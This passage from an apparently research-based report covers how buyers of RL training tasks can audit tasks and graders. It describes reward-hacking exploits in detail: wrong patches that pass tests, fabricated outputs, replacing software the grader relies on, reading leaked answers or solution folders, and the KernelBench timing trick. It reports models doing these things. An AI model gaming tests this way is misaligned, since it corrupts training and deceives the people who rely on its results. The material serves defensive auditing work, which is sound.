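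Most of the gap arises because some tasks are easier to pass, whether honestly or not, so it doesn't show that the leaderboard entries passed by cheating. All 28 hackable tasks were among the 32 for which the attacker wrote any passing patch, right or wrong, and those 32 had nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets of equally passable tasks, the remaining difference could have been chance (p = 0.09).

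Rajan then combined three runs of the attacker and counted a task as hackable if at least two runs had succeeded. The hackable tasks still had higher pass rates than other equally passable tasks (p = 0.014). This is some evidence that weak tests raise scores, but the comparison is narrow because 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker could pass in any run were hackable in at least one. The agreement of 130 entries adds less evidence than it seems to, because all of them attempted the same 49 tasks.

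Pass rates also can't confirm that a list of hackable tasks is correct. An earlier version of Rajan's study used a weaker attacker and listed 14 hackable tasks, and 123 of the 134 entries did better on those than on the other tasks. But three of the 14 had been passed only with the correct fix, so they did not belong on the list. Without them, the gap fell from 14.1 points to 7.6, and random sets of tasks often had a gap that large.

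Rajan's study shows that hackable tasks look like ordinary, fairly easy tasks. A buyer who discards tasks that models hardly ever pass would tend to discard sound ones and keep hackable ones. Rajan did not calculate item-rest correlations, so the study doesn't show directly whether hackable tasks would pass that check too.

If mainly weak models use an exploit, it may lower the task's correlation enough for someone to notice, but it won't if mainly strong models use it. The evidence on which models use exploits is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on long projects and found that both strong and weak models scored close to the maximum on visible tests. Weak models did much worse on hidden tests, so the visible tests had concealed a real difference in quality. In *EvilGenie* (2025), the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated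 at higher rates on ambiguous problems.

A weakness shared by much of a batch would be worse. If a vendor uses the same faulty grading code for 150 of 200 tasks, the models that exploit it will have the highest rest scores. The 150 hackable tasks will correlate well with one another, and the 50 sound tasks may look suspicious, because exam statistics depend on most of the questions being good. The buyer can protect against this by calculating rest scores on tasks it already trusts, rather than on the vendor's batch.

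### Working with few models

Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models, including large ones, from at least ten organisations. In their GSM8K trials, the flags became more accurate as they added models and as they added organisations. But they added all of an organisation's models at once, so the trials can't separate the effect of more organisations from the effect of more models.

Small trials produce many false alarms. If a sound task's true correlation is 0.3, a trial with ten independent models will give a negative correlation about one time in five. In a batch of 1,000 such tasks, about 200 would wrongly look faulty. With 70 models, a negative correlation would occur less than one time in 100.

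Still, a small trial is much better than none if the models differ widely in ability. Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with smaller groups of models that still ranged from weak to strong. Of the first 100 questions they flagged, 98 percent had wrong answer keys when they used 114 models, 90 percent with 29, 85 percent with 15 and 71 percent with seven.

The cost seems manageable, at least for coding tasks. According to Ge and colleagues, running a model through all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, or $0.70 to $1 per attempt. One attempt by each of 60 models would therefore cost $42 to $60 per task, well below the usual purchase price. Finding 60 suitable models is harder. A buyer with an exclusive contract may be unable or unwilling to send its tasks to a competitor's model, which would limit it to its own models and those with public weights.

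The buyer can test tasks on checkpoints of its own models, which are copies saved at intervals during training. Later checkpoints are usually more capable, so the buyer knows roughly how they should rank. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a method that could be applied to checkpoints. They took six models in order of ability, collected 20 answers from each to every question, and flagged a question if stronger models had lower pass rates and the decline was larger than chance could easily explain. When they inspected some of the flagged questions, they found wrong answer keys, duplicate options and a fault in their own processing of the answers.

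The share of questions flagged varied with both the question set and the models used. With the Qwen3 family of models, it was 8 percent for a set of maths problems and 56 percent for GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Small models were probably guessing on many of the GPQA questions, which would make the order of the models meaningless. Rechecking more than half of a batch also saves a reviewer little time. For GSM8K, the share flagged was 4 percent with one family of models and 28 percent with a mixture.

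Hu and colleagues also tested how using fewer answers or fewer models would affect the decisions. Cutting from 20 answers per model to 15 left at least 90 percent of the decisions unchanged on every benchmark, but cutting from six models to three left as few as 66 percent unchanged. A buyer with a fixed budget should therefore usually add models before adding more answers per model.

Using the method on six checkpoints would take 120 attempts per task, which would cost $84 to $120 at the SWE-bench prices. A sound task might produce pass rates of 0, 5, 10, 25, 40 and 55 percent from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Rates that fall from 30 percent to zero suggest a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects good work. If the rate jumps from zero to 90 percent between two checkpoints that perform similarly on other tasks, the later one may have found an exploit, although it may instead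 have learned the skill.

But all the checkpoints come from one model, so they will share many of its misconceptions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, discusses comparisons between language models using a formula from survey statistics for how much information is lost when observations are related. If the results of n models have a correlation of ρ with one another, they give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much as 1.8 independent models.

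Repeated attempts by one model can be worth even less for this purpose. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same answers ten times and found that the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Sixty-four attempts by one model are not equivalent to 64 test takers, but repetition is the right way to estimate how often that model passes a task, which a buyer needs to know before training on it.

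Using models from different developers may help less than one would expect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. The models erred in the same direction on the same questions, and pairs from one family were not clearly more alike than pairs from different families. Measuring the overlap in models' errors directly is safer. Land and Bikel chose their models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more, and a buyer can apply the same rule to its grid.

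Every model in a trial should use the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed from 168 to 317 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the scaffold. If the models use different scaffolds, a task may look odd only because it suits a particular scaffold.

A buyer can also ask vendors for their existing results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should also publish the result of every attempt, because they have already paid for the attempts and an average hides faulty questions. Its OpenEval archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. In response to the objection that published questions end up in training data, the paper suggests delaying publication or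 restricting access.

Vendors of exclusive tasks can't publish their results, but they could give the results to the buyer along with the tasks. The records should name the model and scaffold used for each attempt. Liu and colleagues studied 134 entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, and only 61 had a single usable model name.

### Reading transcripts of odd results

Once the statistics have flagged a task, someone has to find out why by reading the transcripts, which record each model's actions during an attempt and sometimes its written reasoning. If strong models fail a task that weak models pass, the strong models' failed attempts are the best place to start. The answer key may be wrong, or the grader may have rejected their work over a detail such as a file name.

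A batch of 1,000 tasks with 120 attempts at each produces 120,000 transcripts, more than anyone can read. Task difficulty is one guide to which ones to choose. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played puzzle games that contained deliberate loopholes, and most of them used the loopholes more often as the games got harder. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on 20 coding tasks. More of the models tended to attempt cheating on tasks where scores varied more, and the two tasks with no observed attempts were among those where scores varied least. Hard tasks with a mixture of high and low scores therefore deserve priority, and they are also the tasks models learn most from in RL training.

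Someone should also read passing attempts at tasks whose statistics look normal, because a well-hidden exploit does not show up in the statistics. If one in five passing attempts at a task used an exploit, a reader who checks five at random has a 67 percent chance of seeing at least one that did (1 − 0.8⁵), and checking ten raises this to 89 percent. The reader can begin with passing attempts that took far fewer steps than the others, or that came from a model much weaker than the models that failed.

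*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers checked their environments before training began, then kept examining rollouts during the run and made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. In one public environment the feedback contained the names of hidden tests, and another included problems with no text. These fixes came from a full training run, which has far more attempts than a trial would. Transcripts can only show exploits that some model has already used, so a short trial on weaker models will miss those that a more capable model finds later.

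## Searching for ways to pass without doing the task

A buyer can look for exploits that no model has used yet by trying to pass tasks without doing the work. Exam bodies rarely attack their own tests in this way, but they have studied how people score well without the knowledge being tested.

### Candidates who score without the knowledge

A test-wise candidate can find the right answer from the way a question is written. NBME's item-writing guide lists the cues, which a good editor can find by reading. The correct option is often longer and more carefully worded than the others, or repeats a word from the question, while options containing "always" or "never" are usually wrong. If a question ends with "an", candidates can rule out any option that begins with a consonant.

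In 1990 the psychologist Stuart Katz and colleagues reported a more direct check. They gave students SAT reading questions without the passages. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored about 20 percent, but the students did far better. They could apparently answer some questions from general knowledge or from hints in the other questions.

A buyer of RL tasks can copy this trial by removing something an honest attempt needs. If the buyer deletes the orders from the revenue-summary task and a model still passes, the model must have remembered the answer, found a copy elsewhere, or satisfied the grader with something that isn't a summary.

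ETS came closest to attacking a grader in *Stumping E-Rater*, a 2001 study of its essay-scoring program. Donald Powers and colleagues explained to writing experts how e-rater worked, then invited them to write graduate admissions test essays that it would score higher or lower than the essays deserved. Two trained readers also scored each essay, and the study measured each writer's success by the gap between the readers' scores and e-rater's.

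The writers were better at getting e-rater to score their essays too high than too low, and some were much more successful than others. One of the most successful wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them dozens of times. Powers and colleagues warned against relying on e-rater alone when the stakes are high.

ETS later added filters that flag essays that are off topic, very repetitive or otherwise odd, so that a person can read them. Then in 2014 Les Perelman, a retired director of writing at MIT, and several students built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, and essay-scoring software rated the results highly. ETS researchers published a filter for that program's essays in 2018.

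### Running an attack on a grader

To test an RL grader the same way, a buyer chooses an attacker, decides what it may see, runs it, and confirms that each passing attempt was actually wrong.

The attacker is usually a strong language model, and it needs to be told explicitly to look for exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two small models that researchers trained on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35 percent. Without that instruction, one still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and the other in fewer than 5 percent. A buyer who only watched the second model work would have missed most of the exploits it could find.

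An attacker's access to information matters at least as much as its capability. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested three models as attackers on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one condition, the attacker saw only what a model doing the task would see. In another, it also received descriptions of publicly known exploits, and in a third, it could read the grader's code.

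| Attacker | Ordinary view | Told of known exploits | Can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 23% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 88% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 95% | 99% |

The figures are shares of attempts that succeeded. The weakest attacker succeeded more often with the grader's code than the strongest did with the ordinary view. A smaller model could already solve all 102 tasks, so these rates don't describe tasks in general. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged which passing attempts, including its own, were exploits.

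Showing the attacker the grader's code partly makes up for the fact that the attacker gets only a few attempts. A model in training normally can't read the grader, but it receives a reward after every rollout, and over thousands of rollouts it can learn a good deal from those rewards about what the grader checks.

The attacker should work in the same environment as the model in training, with the same files and internet restrictions, and should try each task several times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44 percent of its attempts with the ordinary view, but it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 69 percent of the tasks.

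It is easy to forget to check whether a passing attempt exploited the grader, because any pass looks like a success for the attacker. An attacker that fails to find an exploit may just solve the task, and counting that pass as an exploit would make a sound grader look faulty. Powers and colleagues had human readers judge what score each essay deserved. For a coding task, the buyer can run both the attacker's program and the reference solution and compare what they do.

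### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench Verified

Rajan used this procedure on the 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified described earlier. The attacker received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix it must not submit. It proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran those rated 7 or more out of 10 through the benchmark's grader.

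Rajan discarded any passing patch that matched the reference solution, ignoring spaces and comments. Rajan then compared how the remaining patches and the reference behaved, using the same kind of model-written script as for the SWE-smith attempts. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference.

Claude Sonnet 4 found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 percent). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8 percent. The tests were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the attacking model. One wrong patch skipped the correct behaviour only when particular test functions were running. Another worked only for the file names that appeared in the test.

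Without the comparison with the reference, the three tasks that the attacker passed only with the correct fix would have counted as hackable, and the first rate would have been 28.6 percent. When Rajan hid the reference from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches over three runs were the reference solution, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the excerpt. The attacker described one of them as the "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a small correction, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have remembered some of the fixes, since the benchmark is public.

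However, a patch that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, because the difference may affect only something the issue doesn't cover. Rajan therefore gives several stricter counts.

| What counts as a hackable task | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A passing patch differs from the reference on any input tried | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| A person who read the patch also called it a hack | 16.3% | Not checked |
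| The difference appears on an input that the issue describes | 8.2% | 21.8% |
| Any difference, with the reference hidden from the attacker | Not run | 32.0% |
| A difference on a described input, with the reference hidden | Not run | 10.2% |

The loosest count includes some harmless differences, and the strictest may omit wrong behaviour that the issue only implies, so the share of tasks that accept clearly wrong work is probably between the two. Hiding the reference from the attacker more closely matches training conditions, but a buyer who has the reference has little reason to withhold it from an attacker whose job is to find faults.

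The sample is small, and Rajan took the first tasks in the dataset, which come from only two of its 12 software projects. Even in a random sample of 49, a rate of 22.4 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 13 to 36 percent. Models from one family wrote both the attacks and the comparison scripts, and a script that tries a dozen inputs can miss a difference. Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, an open training set, but that test produced only 16 usable tasks, two to four of which were hackable.

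Hacking rates on newer benchmarks vary widely. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attempt each task once with the ordinary view and once with the tests visible. It hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, which its makers had released after 404 hours of repairs. Another 35 tasks had a passing patch that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, both after reading the grader.

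These rates measure what a task permits. Models trying to solve the task usually submit far fewer wrong solutions that pass. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the top models on DeepSWE's leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9 percent) were wrong. A rate this low is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for a training set, because training makes a rewarded exploit more common.

Rajan reports that three attacker runs on the SWE-bench tasks cost about $10 in model charges and the comparison scripts cost about $4, far less than the usual price of a single task.

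### The terminal-task audit and its three totals

A much larger search covered five public collections of tasks that a model carries out from a command line. Three frontier models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) received each prompt with an added instruction to pass without solving the task as intended. The models could not see the grader's code.

Of the attempts collected, 4,848 passed. A language model classified 3,632 of these (75 percent) as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. People checked the first 49 tasks with at least one reported exploit and found no false alarms. This supports the model's exploit labels but doesn't show how many exploits it misclassified as honest.

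Three papers from overlapping teams report this audit. All three report 3,632 exploits, but their counts of hackable tasks differ. The earliest is *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), followed by *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) and then a paper by Zeng and colleagues. SETA, the largest of the five collections, consists of automatically generated tasks.

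| Source | Tasks audited | Hackable | Hackable in SETA | Hackable elsewhere | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 (16%) |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 (15%) |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 (53%) |

The totals for tasks audited differ because the collections overlap by 108 tasks, which Zhong and colleagues' total of 1,968 counts twice. Without the duplicates, the total is 1,860 and their rate would be 17 percent.

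The jump from 14 to 47 hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is harder to explain, because Zeng and colleagues describe the same models, instruction and judge as Bercovich and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues' total of 409 is even larger than the 395 candidates that Bercovich and colleagues had before a second round of attacks narrowed the list to 331. The lower figures are safer for this audit because Bercovich and colleagues published the hackable tasks and the attempts for anyone to check. The higher figure could still be closer to the truth for newer attackers, since Claude Opus 5, with the ordinary view, succeeded at least once on 87 percent of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zeng and colleagues selected.

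The attacking models in Bercovich and colleagues' collection differed in how often they solved the task honestly. When told to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,119 exploits and 1,027 honest solutions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,495 exploits and only 38 honest solutions. A buyer who skipped the confirmation step would misclassify nearly half of Claude's results and hardly any of Gemini's.

The most common exploit, used in 2,243 of the 3,632 attempts, was to pass the tests with a program that had no real logic. In 1,071 attempts the model fabricated the expected output, in 529 it read the grader or the stored answers, and in 428 it replaced software that the grader relied on. Some attempts belong to several groups. In one task, a script was supposed to diagnose failing disks from their data. The model's script ignored the data and based its reports on file names that described each disk's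 condition.

A task may also have several weaknesses. One SETA task required a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. Attackers passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process, and substituting a tool that always reported the three sizes. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would have left the other two, so a buyer should keep searching after the first success.

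All of these tasks are public, so their rates may not apply to purchased ones. SETA is probably the best guide of the five for a vendor that generates tasks automatically, but it is less useful for one that pays an accountant to design each task and its grader.

### Feeding wrong answers to the grader

A buyer can give the grader outputs that are known to be wrong, which tests it without anyone having to think of an exploit and carry it out. In grader mutation, a program damages the reference solution's output in a known way and submits it. If the grader accepts the damaged output, it has failed to check whatever the program damaged.

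Rajan tried this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks require scientific results such as fitted measurements and reconstructed maps. No language model was needed to make the 780 damaged outputs, which had changes such as numbers multiplied by a constant, added noise, shuffled rows, missing data and "not a number" values. Graders for 35 tasks accepted no outputs with errors clearly beyond their stated precision. Four accepted outputs with errors that were too large, including a map whose values were all 34 percent too high. The fifth faulty grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables in which the locations of those minimums were "not a number".

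The one-attempt attacks had not hacked any of the five, and a more persistent attacker, with up to an hour per task, failed on the four that it finished. Attackers look for shortcuts, and an output that is 34 percent too high isn't an obvious shortcut if it takes as much work to produce as the right answer. But a model that made an honest mistake of that size in training would still get full reward. Mutation, by contrast, tests only how the grader treats the final output, so it wouldn't reveal that a model can read the answer from a file or replace a program that the grader uses.

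Fuzzing uses a wider range of generated inputs, which don't have to start from the reference. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated answers to simple maths problems, calls to software tools and short programs, each labelled in advance as right or wrong. Ray then ran these through graders made deliberately lax and through stricter versions. The lax graders accepted 83 percent of the wrong maths answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none.

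Those percentages are weak evidence of how common such faults are, because Ray inserted the faults deliberately. The tests of existing software are more useful. Math-verify, an open-source checker for maths answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. In all 10, the right number appeared somewhere in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Whether these are false passes depends on the prompt. If it asked for a clearly marked final answer, they are, and a model could learn to mention several numbers without choosing one.

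A second open-source tool, which checks the structure of data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. The set contained no correct calls, and the tool might have rejected those too, so the result doesn't show that it can tell correct calls from wrong ones. A buyer should therefore include correct outputs, in several formats, along with the wrong ones.

Ray also measured how quickly a simple search finds a weakness when it receives only the grader's score, not its code. The search chose from a fixed pool of answer types and found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 maths trials, and within four tries in all of them. Real models would need longer, because the pool was full of likely exploits.

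The revenue task's specification already lists some outputs that must fail, such as several guesses for one region. A program can generate hundreds more, including many that the contractor didn't anticipate, by doubling a total, swapping two regions or replacing a number with "nan". The "nan" replacement would have exposed the weakness in the Python grader.

### Answers left in the environment

If the model can find the answer in the environment, it can copy it and pass even a perfect grader, because the copied answer is correct. Comparing outputs with the reference or testing the grader on mutated outputs will not reveal the copying. The buyer has to search the environment for the answer or record what the model opens during each attempt.

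Coding tasks from real projects are especially prone to this, because the repository's history may include the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, used a language model to search records of its own evaluations and had people check the successes the model found. In SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the history, though never at the fix it needed. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 went online and read a newer version of the code. Removing the history from the model's copy of the repository would not have prevented that.

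NIST found similar cases in Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which a model must find a secret string. GPT-5 used published walkthroughs to solve puzzles three times, and o3 did so once. Models also found a secret string that was accidentally included in a task's configuration file. These counts are low, but they come from 2025 models and a search tool that can miss cases. NIST also found many more failed attempts to cheat than successful ones. For example, models edited the tests in SWE-bench tasks, but this did not help because the grader restores the original tests before running them.

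The most worrying report comes from CMLKevin and Sun (2026), who write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi built and released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked answers through their repository history. They state this in one sentence, with no sample size or method, and link to an article by the evaluation company Vals AI for examples of reward hacking. They also plan to offer audits of this kind to Chinese developers. The figure is a good reason to check the repository history in any purchased coding task, but it is too poorly documented to use as an estimate of how many tasks leak answers this way.

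Current models often open a file containing the answer if they come across one. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave each of 89 terminal tasks a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note describing its contents. Software recorded every time a model opened one of these files. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one on 34.5 percent of tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 44.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7 percent.

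A general warning to avoid unintended solutions cut the first two rates to 15.9 and 25.0 percent, but Gemini's rose to 59.8 percent. When the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, while Gemini still opened a file on 16.3 percent of tasks. A buyer can't rely on such a prohibition, because writing it requires knowing where the leak is.

Some models may have thought they were allowed to use the files. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The model's motive makes little difference to a buyer, because a training algorithm would reward the copied solution either way. NIST similarly counts a solution to an evaluation as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent.

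Recording software like this lets a buyer log which files each attempt opens and examine any that an honest solution would not need. This is more dependable than asking a language model to read transcripts, but it covers only the places someone chose to monitor, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

They also found that how often a model cheats on one test poorly predicts how often it cheats on another. Four of the models exploited 78 to 100 percent of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2 percent in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench. A buyer who wants to find several kinds of weakness should use several attackers.

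### Reporting what a search found

A statement that 20 percent of a batch is hackable means little without the attacker's name, what it had access to and how many times it tried. Rajan's 49 tasks produced rates from 8 to 58 percent depending on the attacker, its access and the rule for confirming an exploit. Repeated runs also raise the rate. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each run, but 35 different tasks (71 percent) across all three. A vendor could halve its reported rate by using last year's model, or by running it once with the grader hidden.

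A useful report would state that Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown the tests and part of the reference, searched 49 tasks three times and found 28, 29 and 28 of them hackable. It would also define a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. The buyer can then repeat the search on another vendor's tasks under the same conditions and compare the results. The buyer should also ask how many passing attempts nobody could classify, since counting the 35 unsettled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 as hackable would raise its rate from 23 to 58 percent.

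A search that finds no exploit shows only that the attacker failed with the access and number of attempts it had. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, which rewards models for writing fast programs for graphics chips. The grader divides the reference program's running time by the submission's, so a submission can look fast by slowing the reference down. Attackers that could read the grader found this exploit twice, while those that could not read it never found it in 49 attempts.

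Forty-nine failed attempts are consistent with a chance of success as high as 6 percent per attempt. If the chance were 1 percent, all 49 attempts would miss the exploit 61 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁹). All the basic KernelBench tasks use the same grader, and at that rate a training run with 10,000 rollouts on them would find the exploit about 100 times on average, even if the model never got better at looking for it.

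## Checking graders that exercise judgement

Some tasks require work that software tests and stored answers can't score, such as a memo comparing several companies. An LLM judge scores this work against the contractor's rubric. Attacking the judge may expose exploits, but the buyer also needs to know how often it misjudges ordinary attempts. Exam boards have the same concern about the people who mark essays.

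### How exam boards control their markers

The scoring guide is the first thing to check. If it awards three marks for a "thorough and accurate explanation", each marker has to decide what counts as thorough. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes researchers who replaced this wording with a requirement to include a particular concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between markers by up to 30 percent.

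Markers then study sample answers that several experts have scored and agreed on. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) calls for samples in a variety of styles and odd cases such as off-topic answers. Before marking real answers, each marker must pass a qualifying test on answers that experts have already scored.

During live marking in England, most boards that mark on screen use "seeds". Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that senior examiners agree marks for a selection of real answers and mix those answers at random into each examiner's work. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds. According to WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, examiners for that Welsh board mark eight seeds for each question. A board may pause an examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones, retrain them and recheck their earlier marking.

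Boards allow for honest differences of opinion. Ofqual's *Exam marking: how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) gives the example of an answer worth 6 marks out of 8, where 5, 6 or 7 would be within tolerance. A one-mark question would probably have no tolerance.

Double marking, in which two people mark the same answer independently, measures consistency, whereas seeds measure accuracy against an agreed score. A third marker can settle large disagreements (adjudication). The gain in accuracy may be small. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports Ofqual's estimate that double marking every English exam would correct the grades of about one pupil in 100. Adding a third marker for large disagreements would raise this to about four in 100, but would take at least 2.5 times as many markers as were available.

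Markers' standards can also drift over the years. One programme that ETS describes mixed 2,000 old answers into the current year's marking. If answers that had originally scored 2 now averaged above 2.25 or below 1.75, staff looked for the cause.

### Separating a harsh marker from weak answers

Exam researchers distinguish several kinds of marker error. A severe marker scores everything low. A marker with central tendency avoids both ends of the scale, so weak answers score too high and strong ones too low. Halo occurs when a marker's general impression affects the scores for separate qualities, for instance when a well-written memo earns undeserved marks for accuracy.

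A low average doesn't prove severity, because the marker may have received weak answers. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two by adding a number for each marker's severity to the Rasch model described earlier:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the chance that the marker gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the chance of the next score down. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ is the marker's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up from score k−1 to k. For a pass-or-fail decision on a single criterion, we can set δ and τ to zero, which leaves:

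log(P_pass / P_fail) = θ − ρ

Suppose marker A passes 73 percent of one set of answers, marker B passes 27 percent of another, and the answers within each set are equally good. The left-hand side of the formula (the log-odds of a pass) is about 1 for A and −1 for B. This gap of 2 could come from a difference between the markers, between the two sets of answers, or both.

The exam board now asks B to mark some of A's answers, and B passes 50 percent of them, which is a log-odds of 0. B is therefore 1 point harsher than A on the same answers. The other point must come from a difference between the two sets of answers, so the model predicts that A would pass only half of the second set.

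| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 73% | 50% (predicted) |
| Marker B | 50% | 27% |

B is harsh and also received weaker answers. The board could work this out only because both markers had marked some of the same answers. Assigning answers at random would also have let the board detect B's harshness, since neither marker would then have received a weaker set on average. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* suggests adjusting scores with this kind of model as an alternative to marking every answer twice.

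### LLM judges as markers

Researchers have begun to apply rater models to LLM judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLMs marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They looked similar on the usual measure, correlation with the human marks, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. But on a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 below. Correlation can't detect this difference, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

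On four sets of English essays, the 11 judges' average scores spanned 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1 percent. A range across 11 judges will naturally exceed a gap between two people, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much by standard deviation, which is a fairer comparison.

How much severity matters in RL depends on how the developer uses the score. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a judge that takes 20 points off every attempt doesn't affect the comparison. But if the developer converts scores into passes and fails at a fixed mark, severity produces false rejects and leniency produces false passes. Halo can do harm in either case, because it raises some attempts at a task above others for the wrong reason.

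With a pass mark of 600, Sunkavalli found that one harsh judge wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 percent. After an adjustment based on 100 essays with human marks, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. Total errors fell from 57 to 26 percent, a clear improvement for an exam. The adjustment might make the judge worse for RL, because training reinforces whatever passes and wrong passes increased. The human marks came from practice-essay websites and may be unreliable, so some of the errors attributed to the judge may be the human markers' mistakes.

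A judge's scores can change when its developer replaces it with a new version. Sunkavalli studied five version changes, and all of them shifted the scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Re-marking 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. A buyer should therefore keep the judge on one version and repeat the tests before switching to another.

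Sunkavalli also found that scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo. It is unclear whether judges show more halo than people. The planned comparison suggested they might, but in a later comparison, where people and judges scored the same qualities of the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two human markers.

The order of a rubric's questions can also affect a model's ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine models ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments, then asked them again in reverse order. Four of the nine, all among the less capable, became significantly less likely to give high ratings. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next rating up fell by nearly half. People wrote these comments, so the effect may differ in size when models judge other models' work, but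 a buyer can easily check by running a rubric in two orders.

LLM judges that agree with people about quality may still differ from them in which cases are hard to rate. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small models rate 1,600 news summaries, then fitted one many-facet Rasch model to those ratings and another to people's. They counted a case as hard if its ratings were still far from the Rasch model's predictions after allowing for quality and severity. Between the larger models and human experts, estimates of quality correlated at 0.69, but estimates of hardness correlated at only 0.09.

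The LLM judges had the most trouble with factual consistency, meaning whether a summary matched its source. About 75 percent of these cases were harder than the models' own average, while 51 percent were harder than the average for people. People had more trouble with coherence. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges may do better. Still, a buyer who sends experts only the cases that seem difficult to a person could miss many of the judge's mistakes.

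### A qualifying test for the judge

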